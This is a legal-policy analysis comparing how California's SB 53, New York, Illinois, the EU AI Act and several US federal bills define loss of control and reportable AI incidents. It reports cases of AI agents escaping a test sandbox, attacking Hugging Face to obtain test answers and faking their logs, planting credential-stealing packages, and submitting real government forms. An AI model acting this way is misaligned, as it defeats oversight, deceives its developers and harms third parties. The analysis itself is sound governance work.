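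The wording of the three behaviours also leaves much open to interpretation. "Meaningful" oversight is an evaluative standard, and SB 53 doesn't specify how much checking is enough. The definition includes a test of whether the model's conduct would be murder if a human had committed it. Murder generally depends on a state of mind, and the definition doesn't specify whether to assume the hypothetical human had it. "Evading" suggests that the model acts to escape control, which leaves out a system whose operators have stopped watching it. The phrase "developer or user" doesn't specify whose control counts when the two want different things. A chatbot that refuses a user's request to write malware is resisting the user's control because its developer trained it to, and only the definition's other conditions keep this from counting as a catastrophic risk.

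A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm caused by a model combined with other software also doesn't count if the model didn't materially contribute to it, though the second condition already requires a material contribution.

### What a California developer has to report

A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

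- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results;
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

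The loss of control provision can apply when only one person is hurt. A broken arm is a bodily injury, so the developer of the warehouse model has to report the accident if the ninety seconds amounted to a loss of control and that loss of control caused the injury. If the robot had narrowly missed the worker, the developer would have nothing to report under this provision, however long the model had ignored the supervisor.

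Property damage alone doesn't make a loss of control reportable under California's SB 53. If a model escapes its developer and destroys $900 million worth of company records without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer doesn't have to report it, unless a court decides that a risk of losing $1 billion can materialise in a smaller loss. *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the provision as covering a loss of control that results in "injury or major property damage". The provision doesn't mention property damage, so a company relying on the guide would report more than it has to.

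Only the provision on deception can apply before any harm occurs, but it requires an increase in catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A developer who catches a model falsifying its activity log would have to report it only if the deception made a disaster of that size more likely.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a model is running uncontrolled on a hospital's computers but hasn't yet hurt anyone, the developer has no duty under this law to warn anybody, unless the model also used the kind of deception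 covered by the fourth provision. To require reports of near misses, legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident as well as the deadline.

### "Loss of control" has no definition in SB 53

The statute's definitions section covers twelve terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "loss of control". The section uses the word "control" in two senses without explaining either. In the definition of "affiliate", it means one company's power over another.

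The warehouse accident was not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control took one press of a button. Under the engineering approach of Barrett and colleagues, it was a loss of control if the warehouse's safety constraints required a prompt stop. The legislature chose neither definition, so whether the developer has to report a broken arm depends on which one a court finds more persuasive.

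A court would probably begin with the rest of the statute. SB 53 refers to a model "evading" control in one definition and to "loss" of control in the other, and courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words for different things. Loss is broader, since people can lose control without the model evading it, as when a network cable fails and the robots carry on unsupervised. The statute covers tampering with a model's weights, or removing them, in a separate provision, which suggests that a thief running a stolen model does not count as a loss of control.

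The legislature's findings, which state the Act's purpose at its start, express concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are the malicious uses, so loss of control is presumably the malfunction. But the findings list it among catastrophic risks, while the reporting provision covers a loss of control that injures one person. A developer could cite the findings to argue that ninety seconds in a warehouse is far too trivial to count as loss of control. The state could answer that the injury requirement would make little sense if only catastrophes counted, since a separate provision covers catastrophes.

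Judges may get few chances to settle what "loss of control" means. The developer must first decide whether an incident qualifies, because its report has to explain why it does. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information. Companies and officials could therefore develop a working meaning of the term that outsiders can't easily check.

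SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department must favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. It has no similar duty to consider whether outsiders could recognise a loss of control.

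### What New York and Illinois copied and changed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat both of California's definitions almost word for word. Both texts keep the count threshold, the single-incident requirement, the three behaviours and the four kinds of reportable event, and neither defines "loss of control".

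New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act by replacing the original text with one much closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amendment uses the same $500 million revenue threshold to define a large frontier developer. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

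The most relevant change for an undefined term is when the reporting deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer still debating whether the warehouse accident was a loss of control might claim that it hasn't discovered one. An Illinois developer has 72 hours from learning facts that would establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's 72 hours can start the same way or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers in Illinois and New York therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off their decision. But the reasonable-belief test helps only when the facts are uncertain, not when the engineers know what the robot did but disagree about whether it counts as a loss of control.

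New York's findings also omit the only clue to what the phrase means. They repeat California's concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but leave out the words about malfunctions and loss of control. The Illinois Act has no findings and goes straight from its title to its definitions. Judges in those states could look to California's findings for guidance but wouldn't have to follow them, so the same wording could come to mean different things in the three states.

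Two other provisions in New York's law affect borderline cases. The first excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage, so a $5 billion drop in a developer's stock market value after an embarrassing incident doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold. The second expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. In the warehouse case, the developer might argue that the robot's brakes were responsible.

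The governor of Illinois signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The duty to publish a framework and the requirement for yearly independent audits do not begin until 1 January 2028. Auditors will check whether a large developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, which includes having a procedure for identifying critical safety incidents. They may therefore be among the first outsiders to see how companies interpret that term.

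### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act doesn't define loss of control or use it as a trigger. Its closest reference is in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The binding articles use two other terms.

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model. The Act sets no minimum number of victims and lists no behaviours. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the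 capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Developers of such models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act leaves the list of risks open, and the Code of Practice names loss of control as one of them.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, as in California's provision on loss of control, but the definition does not require that people lost control. If the worker's injury counts as serious harm to health, the warehouse accident is a serious incident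 even if the supervisor never gave an order and the robot did exactly what its operators told it to do.

A disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. If an AI system blacks out a region for a day, the disruption is serious, but engineers can reverse it. The blackout would have to qualify in some other way, for example because a patient died.

The definition refers to incidents involving an AI *system*, while the duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office falls on developers of *models* with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission has accepted as an adequate way to comply, fills this gap for developers who sign it. It covers incidents in which their model was involved. Initial reports are due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms, and within five days for serious cybersecurity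 breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. A developer may therefore have to report an escape that hasn't injured anyone, a near miss that California's definition leaves out.

### The Risk Evaluation Act's seven behaviours

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

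- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals different from the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

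Only the last mentions harm. The warehouse robot easily meets the definition because the model behaved contrary to an instruction, and so does a spelling checker that changes a word its user told it to leave alone. The bill sets a computing threshold for the "advanced" systems it regulates, but its definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any AI system.

The words "designers or operators" make the definition broader still. If a designer forbids a model from giving out personal addresses and an operator tells it to provide one, the model will disobey one of them whether it refuses or complies. Under a literal reading, either response is a loss-of-control scenario.

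A court might use the word "otherwise" to narrow the list. The word implies that the six earlier behaviours are also ways of being unpredictable and harmful to humanity, so a spelling checker that disobeyed instructions but did no harm wouldn't count. But the senators could have mentioned harm in the opening words if they wanted all seven behaviours to involve it. A judge who accepted the narrower reading would also have to decide what harms "humanity", which is difficult because the term is collective.

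The breadth matters less than it would in a reporting law, because no duty to report depends on it. A loss-of-control scenario is one kind of "adverse AI incident". Others include scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems to estimate how likely such incidents are. Developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training would have to take part, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Those that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

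Even so, the definition doesn't help testers much. Every advanced model sometimes fails to follow an instruction, so under this definition the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario is close to 100 per cent for all of them. The Department would have to report on the seven behaviours separately to distinguish dangerous systems from those that only make mistakes.

Bill trackers differ on how far the bill has got. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows only its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, while The Lobby News' page of the same title (2025) lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee. Neither records a vote by the full Senate.

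### The AI Kill Switch Act and unintended goals

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, uses one of those seven behaviours as its main test. The text Lieu published defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", changing its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

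This wording excludes the spelling checker, which isn't powerful enough to be a covered system and has no goal of its own. But it makes the definition depend on what a system is trying to do. When the warehouse model ignored the supervisor, it may have been pursuing the goal its operator gave it, which was to move the pallets. Disobedience in a high-stakes context is one of the definition's illustrations, but grammatically each illustration is a way of pursuing an unintended goal, so disobedience alone doesn't meet the test. An investigator can learn from the logs what the model did, but may not be able to tell whether it had a different goal or pursued the right one badly.

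The phrase "developer or operator" is unclear here too. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to empty bank accounts, which he intends but its developer didn't. If a goal is unintended whenever either of them didn't intend it, this is a loss of control. If it's unintended only when neither of them intended it, this is misuse by somebody in full control. The second reading is more sensible, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by writing "neither the developer nor the operator."

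The four "covered incidents" are a loss-of-control scenario; sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage; and concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Only unintended conduct has a numerical threshold, set at a fifth of California's number of deaths and a tenth of its dollar amount. Concealment must be by the system, but the sabotage provision doesn't specify who must act, so an employee who cut the cable to the off switch would cause a covered incident even if the AI system behaved perfectly.

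A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order the company to act in proportion to the danger, up to shutting the system down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

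The Secretary can act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so an expected incident isn't enough. An ignored shutdown command can itself be the incident, which makes this requirement less restrictive, and an official can check the log for that command within minutes. If the Secretary has to rely on the loss-of-control definition, she must first decide what the system's goal was, possibly while the system is still running.

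The bill's definitions of covered incidents and of the loss-of-control scenario both exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the exclusion could apply to an event like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began in a test.

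Congress's official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions a separate AI Incident Reporting Act from late June, which would require developers to report safety incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the injury

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill uses edited versions of California's two definitions. The definition of catastrophic risk keeps its five conditions, with small changes to the behaviours. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list and requires assistance with a weapon to be "not publicly available" instead of "expert-level".

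The definition of a critical safety incident changes much more. The FRONTIER Act shortens California's "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" to "loss of control of such model". It also removes the requirement of death or injury from the provision on access to a model's weights. Developers would therefore have to report near misses within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

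But the bill doesn't define loss of control either, and the omission matters more here. California's injury requirement excludes trivial cases, however the phrase is interpreted. This bill has no such requirement, so a developer would have to decide whether every ignored command was a loss of control, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to report one. A cautious company might report thousands of trivial malfunctions, while a bolder one might report none, arguing that it could always switch the model off.

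Congress could ask the agency to supply the missing definition. The bill directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model, but its rulemaking section contains no similar instruction about loss of control.

Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a model behaving in one of the three listed ways. Loss of control alone isn't enough, so the Secretary couldn't use this power over the warehouse accident.

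"Imminent" describes the risk rather than the harm. On a literal reading, any catastrophic risk that already exists is "present" and therefore imminent, even if the disaster wouldn't happen for ten years. A court would probably want some urgency before upholding an emergency order, but the definition doesn't require any. The drafters could fix this by requiring the harm itself to be impending.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect reporting under state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal reporting law instead of SB 53 if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal duty to report incidents even when no one is injured would be stricter on that point. If Congress passed the bill and left the state laws in place, Californian developers might use its definition and report many incidents that SB 53 leaves out.

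*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a wider package called the Great American AI Act. In September 2026, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as H.R. 9925, still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The wordings compared

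| Instrument | Object defined | Trigger and consequence | Important undefined words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | Being a large frontier developer brings a duty to publish a framework for managing these risks | "material", "single incident", "meaningful", "evading the control" |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | Any of four events, three of which require harm; report within 15 days | "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" |
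| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same two terms | The same events; report within 72 hours | The same words |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | The same two terms | The same events; report within 72 hours | The same words |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Developing a model with high-impact capabilities brings a duty to assess and reduce these risks | "significant impact", "at scale" |
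| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or another listed harm; report without undue delay | "serious", "irreversible" |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Loss-of-control scenario | None directly; training above 10²⁶ operations brings a duty to take part in testing, which estimates how likely these scenarios are | "scope", "goals", "harmful to humanity" |
| Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss-of-control scenario, as one kind of covered incident | Any covered incident outside testing; report within 15 days and possible shutdown order | "goal", "high-stakes context", "other structured testing" |
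| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | Any of four events, including loss of control without injury; report within 72 hours | "loss of control" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A present or impending catastrophic risk; possible order suspending or restricting the model | "present", "impending" |

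## Did the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face count in law?

The breach probably wasn't a reportable incident under California's SB 53. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has reported an injury. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

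OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had told them to hack inside the test, but not to leave it or attack another company. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

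### Was it a loss of control?

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and the policy definitions disagree about the breach much as they did about the runaway database agent. Under Barrett and colleagues' engineering approach, the limits of the test environment were a safety constraint, so OpenAI lost control as soon as the agents got out. The EU Code of Practice supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI could not reliably direct agents that it didn't know were attacking another company. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible, and Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. Apollo Research's taxonomy would class the breach as a Deviation, because nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion.

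Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing a task that its developer had given it. She may well be right about the cause, but most of the definitions depend on whether people could direct or stop the system, and a badly designed reward can also take that ability away. Her objection would be stronger under the AI Kill Switch Act, whose definition requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, because OpenAI did intend the agents to score well on the test.

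### Three provisions that require harm

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compared the breach with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. They wrote within days of OpenAI's announcement.

Three of the four provisions require actual harm. No injury was reported, so the breach meets neither the provision on model weights nor the one on loss of control. Arnold and Llerena read the provision on catastrophic risks as requiring harm on the statute's full scale, and the breach fell far short of that.

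A lawyer could reply that the breach was an unsupervised cyberattack that caused Hugging Face some loss, and that even a small loss is enough for the risk to have materialised. But this reading would make the statute's $1 billion figure almost irrelevant to reporting.

### Deception without harm

The provision on deception does not require harm. It applies only if the model deceives its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

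Arnold and Llerena thought deception was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, although OpenAI could still reply that deception requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for software.

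The breach also arguably meets the condition about evaluations. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An incident with limited financial harm and no injuries seemed to them far less serious than one that could kill 51 people.

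The lack of victims doesn't settle the matter, because the provision concerns risk, and an incident that harms no one can still show that a system is dangerous. The breach also involved two of the behaviours in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But it remains unproven that a similar escape could foreseeably cause harm on the scale the statute requires.

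The statute also sets no baseline for "increased". The risk had hardly changed since the day before the breach, because the models were just as capable then. But it may have been much higher than OpenAI had previously believed, since the company called the incident unprecedented.

The public also doesn't know whether the unreleased model reached SB 53's computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its companion recommendations for California describe that model as primarily responsible for the breach. If OpenAI trained the model with less computing power than the threshold, the model's conduct falls outside all four provisions, however deceptive or destructive it was.

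### The California hearing and the evaluation exception

The state accepted that the law hadn't applied. At a hearing on privacy and consumer protection on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office receives the reports, so its view will influence developers, but that view doesn't bind a court. Snow gave this view about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their finding about the faked logs.

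KQED gave a broader reason why OpenAI had no duty to report. It said the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe and "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion, but not because OpenAI was running an evaluation.

They differ about how much the exception covers. The exception appears only in the provision on deception, and covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. It would apply if OpenAI had tested whether a model would falsify its logs, and the model did so. A hacking test is designed to elicit something else, even if the model happens to falsify its logs during the test. KQED's reading makes sense only if deceiving the developer is part of the hacking that the test was designed to elicit, which stretches the statute's wording.

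If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers during the same test and a loss of control had caused a patient's death, OpenAI would have had to report the death, because the provision on loss of control has no exception for evaluations. A developer who relied on KQED's summary might think it was exempt. If the provision did have such an exception, companies could avoid much reporting by calling every internal use of a model an evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, would create an exception closer to the one KQED describes, because it excludes all structured testing.

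### Would the EU's duty have applied?

OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but it's unclear whether OpenAI had to. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that, of the harms that make an incident serious under the AI Act, only serious harm to property could plausibly apply here. It thinks "property" probably means physical objects, at least where the Act deals with AI systems, and the breach didn't damage any physical objects.

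The breach may also count under the European Commission's guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. The Institute argues that "self" shows the model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the guidelines would cover the breach of Hugging Face. The prefix alone is weak evidence for this reading. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports it by listing cyber offences by a model as a systemic risk, though neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court.

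The Act's coverage of unreleased models is also uncertain. It essentially applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release the more capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. The duty can apply even if a model contributes only indirectly to a serious incident, so the Institute thinks Sol's involvement could bring the whole event within the duty, including the unreleased model's part. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the argument for a duty would have been much weaker.

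OpenAI's handling of an earlier incident suggests that the uncertainty matters in practice. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute says OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

Older laws may apply to the breach without any definition of loss of control. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To win, he has to show that OpenAI tested its models unsafely or misled the public about how it tested them, but not that the breach met SB 53's reporting threshold. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

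### A high threshold and an unusable concept

The breach exposes two separate faults in SB 53's reporting provisions.

One criticism of SB 53 is that it requires too much harm. It excludes the breach even if everyone agrees that OpenAI lost control. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little it didn't already know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A near miss provides that evidence before anyone gets hurt.

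The other fault is that people can't apply concepts such as deception and loss of control without facts they would normally get from a report. According to Arnold and Llerena, outsiders in July didn't know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, or how much time and effort it took to regain control. These facts would help to establish whether the breach was a loss of control. But under SB 53, somebody has to decide that an incident qualifies before the state receives a report.

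A developer has the logs even if the public doesn't, so the difficulty is greater for the state, which can't check a decision not to report. But developers don't always understand an incident in time either. If OpenAI discovered the breach by 21 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired by 5 August, about three weeks before the outside investigators published their findings on the logs.

Deleting the injury requirement, as the federal FRONTIER Act does, would lower the reporting threshold, but reporting would then depend on an undefined phrase. Even a perfect definition of loss of control would not have made the breach count if the injury requirement had stayed, because nobody was hurt.

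### The proposed amendments

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It described these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

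This wording covers the Hugging Face breach well, and the word "could" extends it to failed attempts. But the duty is only to monitor, so the legislature would have to add a duty to report. The wording also requires a threat to confidential information, so it leaves out an agent that breaks into a power company and switches off a turbine without reading anything. It also leaves out an escape that stays inside the developer's own network.

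Arnold and Llerena would require a developer that knows it has lost control of a model to report that, even if no harm followed. The developer would also have to report some other incidents, without first deciding whether they amounted to a loss of control. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking whether an event was unexpected, indicated advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

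The Institute for Law & AI later turned this approach into specific amendments. It would make four events reportable whether or not harm results:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or removal;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or its disruption.

The Institute prefers these because people can observe them. An engineer can check whether an agent connected to a computer outside the test without deciding what the agent intended or how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The breach would clearly qualify as both a circumvention and a cyberattack. Some cases are still borderline, since an agent that works around a broken tool may be circumventing a control or just doing its job, but a company that reported such a case by mistake would only have filled out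 a short form unnecessarily.

The proposals are harder to apply to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. OpenAI's wording would not cover this incident, because the model bypassed no security controls and took no confidential information. Whether the model circumvented Anthropic's controls depends on whether Anthropic had tried to keep it off live websites. For such cases, the Institute would also have developers report near misses and anything else they consider important to public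 safety, public health or national security.

It also proposes requiring companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a company that doesn't look for incidents is unlikely to have any to report. Reporting would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so the doubt about how much computing power OpenAI used would no longer matter. The Office of Emergency Services could investigate incidents and add new categories by regulation.

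### The case for keeping the threshold high

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Writing a report can take engineers away from containing an incident, and agency staff have to read it. Reports may also contain trade secrets or details of security flaws that an attacker could use.

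The number of incidents could be large. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that, according to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Still, a state agency could handle eighty short reports from one of the largest developers.

A better argument is that reporting could discourage careful testing. The companies that search hardest for dangerous behaviour will find the most, and Bonta has publicly used OpenAI's own count against it. A rival could conclude that it is safer not to search. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and suggest that laws could set minimum standards for testing and let companies combine and anonymise their reports. They would also accept a brief initial notice, with details to follow once the company has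 dealt with the incident.

These concerns justify confidentiality, flexible deadlines and perhaps some protection for companies that report, but they don't justify delaying the duty to report until someone is injured. A company has just as many trade secrets to protect after an injury as before one, and SB 53 already requires very little in a report, mainly the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

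The political argument for the threshold was that it helped get a law passed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the breach.

### Had California changed the law by December 2026?

It had not. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. On 18 September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents by 16 November. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations, which included wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according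 to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could not propose bills to carry out the recommendations until they returned on 7 December.

The federal government had not filled the gap either. In October a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put an official in charge of designing a process for this, as Hoefer reported. The requirement was announced but not enacted in a statute. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November 2026 that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

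In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers those that large developers had recently reported. He therefore assumed that the breach of Hugging Face was a loss of control. Khlaaf disputes this, and the breach would not qualify under several of the policy definitions. If the legislature copies the phrase into SB 53 without defining it, the next developer whose agents escape can still argue that it never lost control because another company stopped them.

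## Does a count of deaths or dollars draw a clear line?

A count of deaths or dollars draws a fairly clear line after a disaster, but a much less clear one before it happens. Its main advantage is that people can use it without agreeing on what control is. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of its agents and still agree that 60 deaths exceed a threshold of 50.

### The case for a number

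With a numerical threshold, developers know in advance which accidents the law covers. A company planning for accidents knows to include one that could kill 500 people but not one that could injure five. If the law referred instead to "grave harm to the public", the company would have to guess how a regulator would interpret the phrase.

A number in the law also makes it harder for officials to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

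A threshold based on deaths or injuries is easy to prove after the event, because hospitals and coroners already count the dead and injured. US federal law, for example, lets the Attorney General help investigate "mass killings" if local police ask. It defines these as three or more killings in a single incident, so officials don't have to judge whether a shooting was severe enough to qualify.

A numerical threshold stops the sorites argument. The line between 50 victims and 51 is arbitrary, but people can obey an arbitrary line if they know where it is.

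SB 53 doesn't avoid all disputes about control, because evading control is one of the three behaviours it lists alongside the count. A cyberattack that kills 60 people can qualify without any argument about control, but there may have to be one before an escape with the same death toll qualifies.

### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

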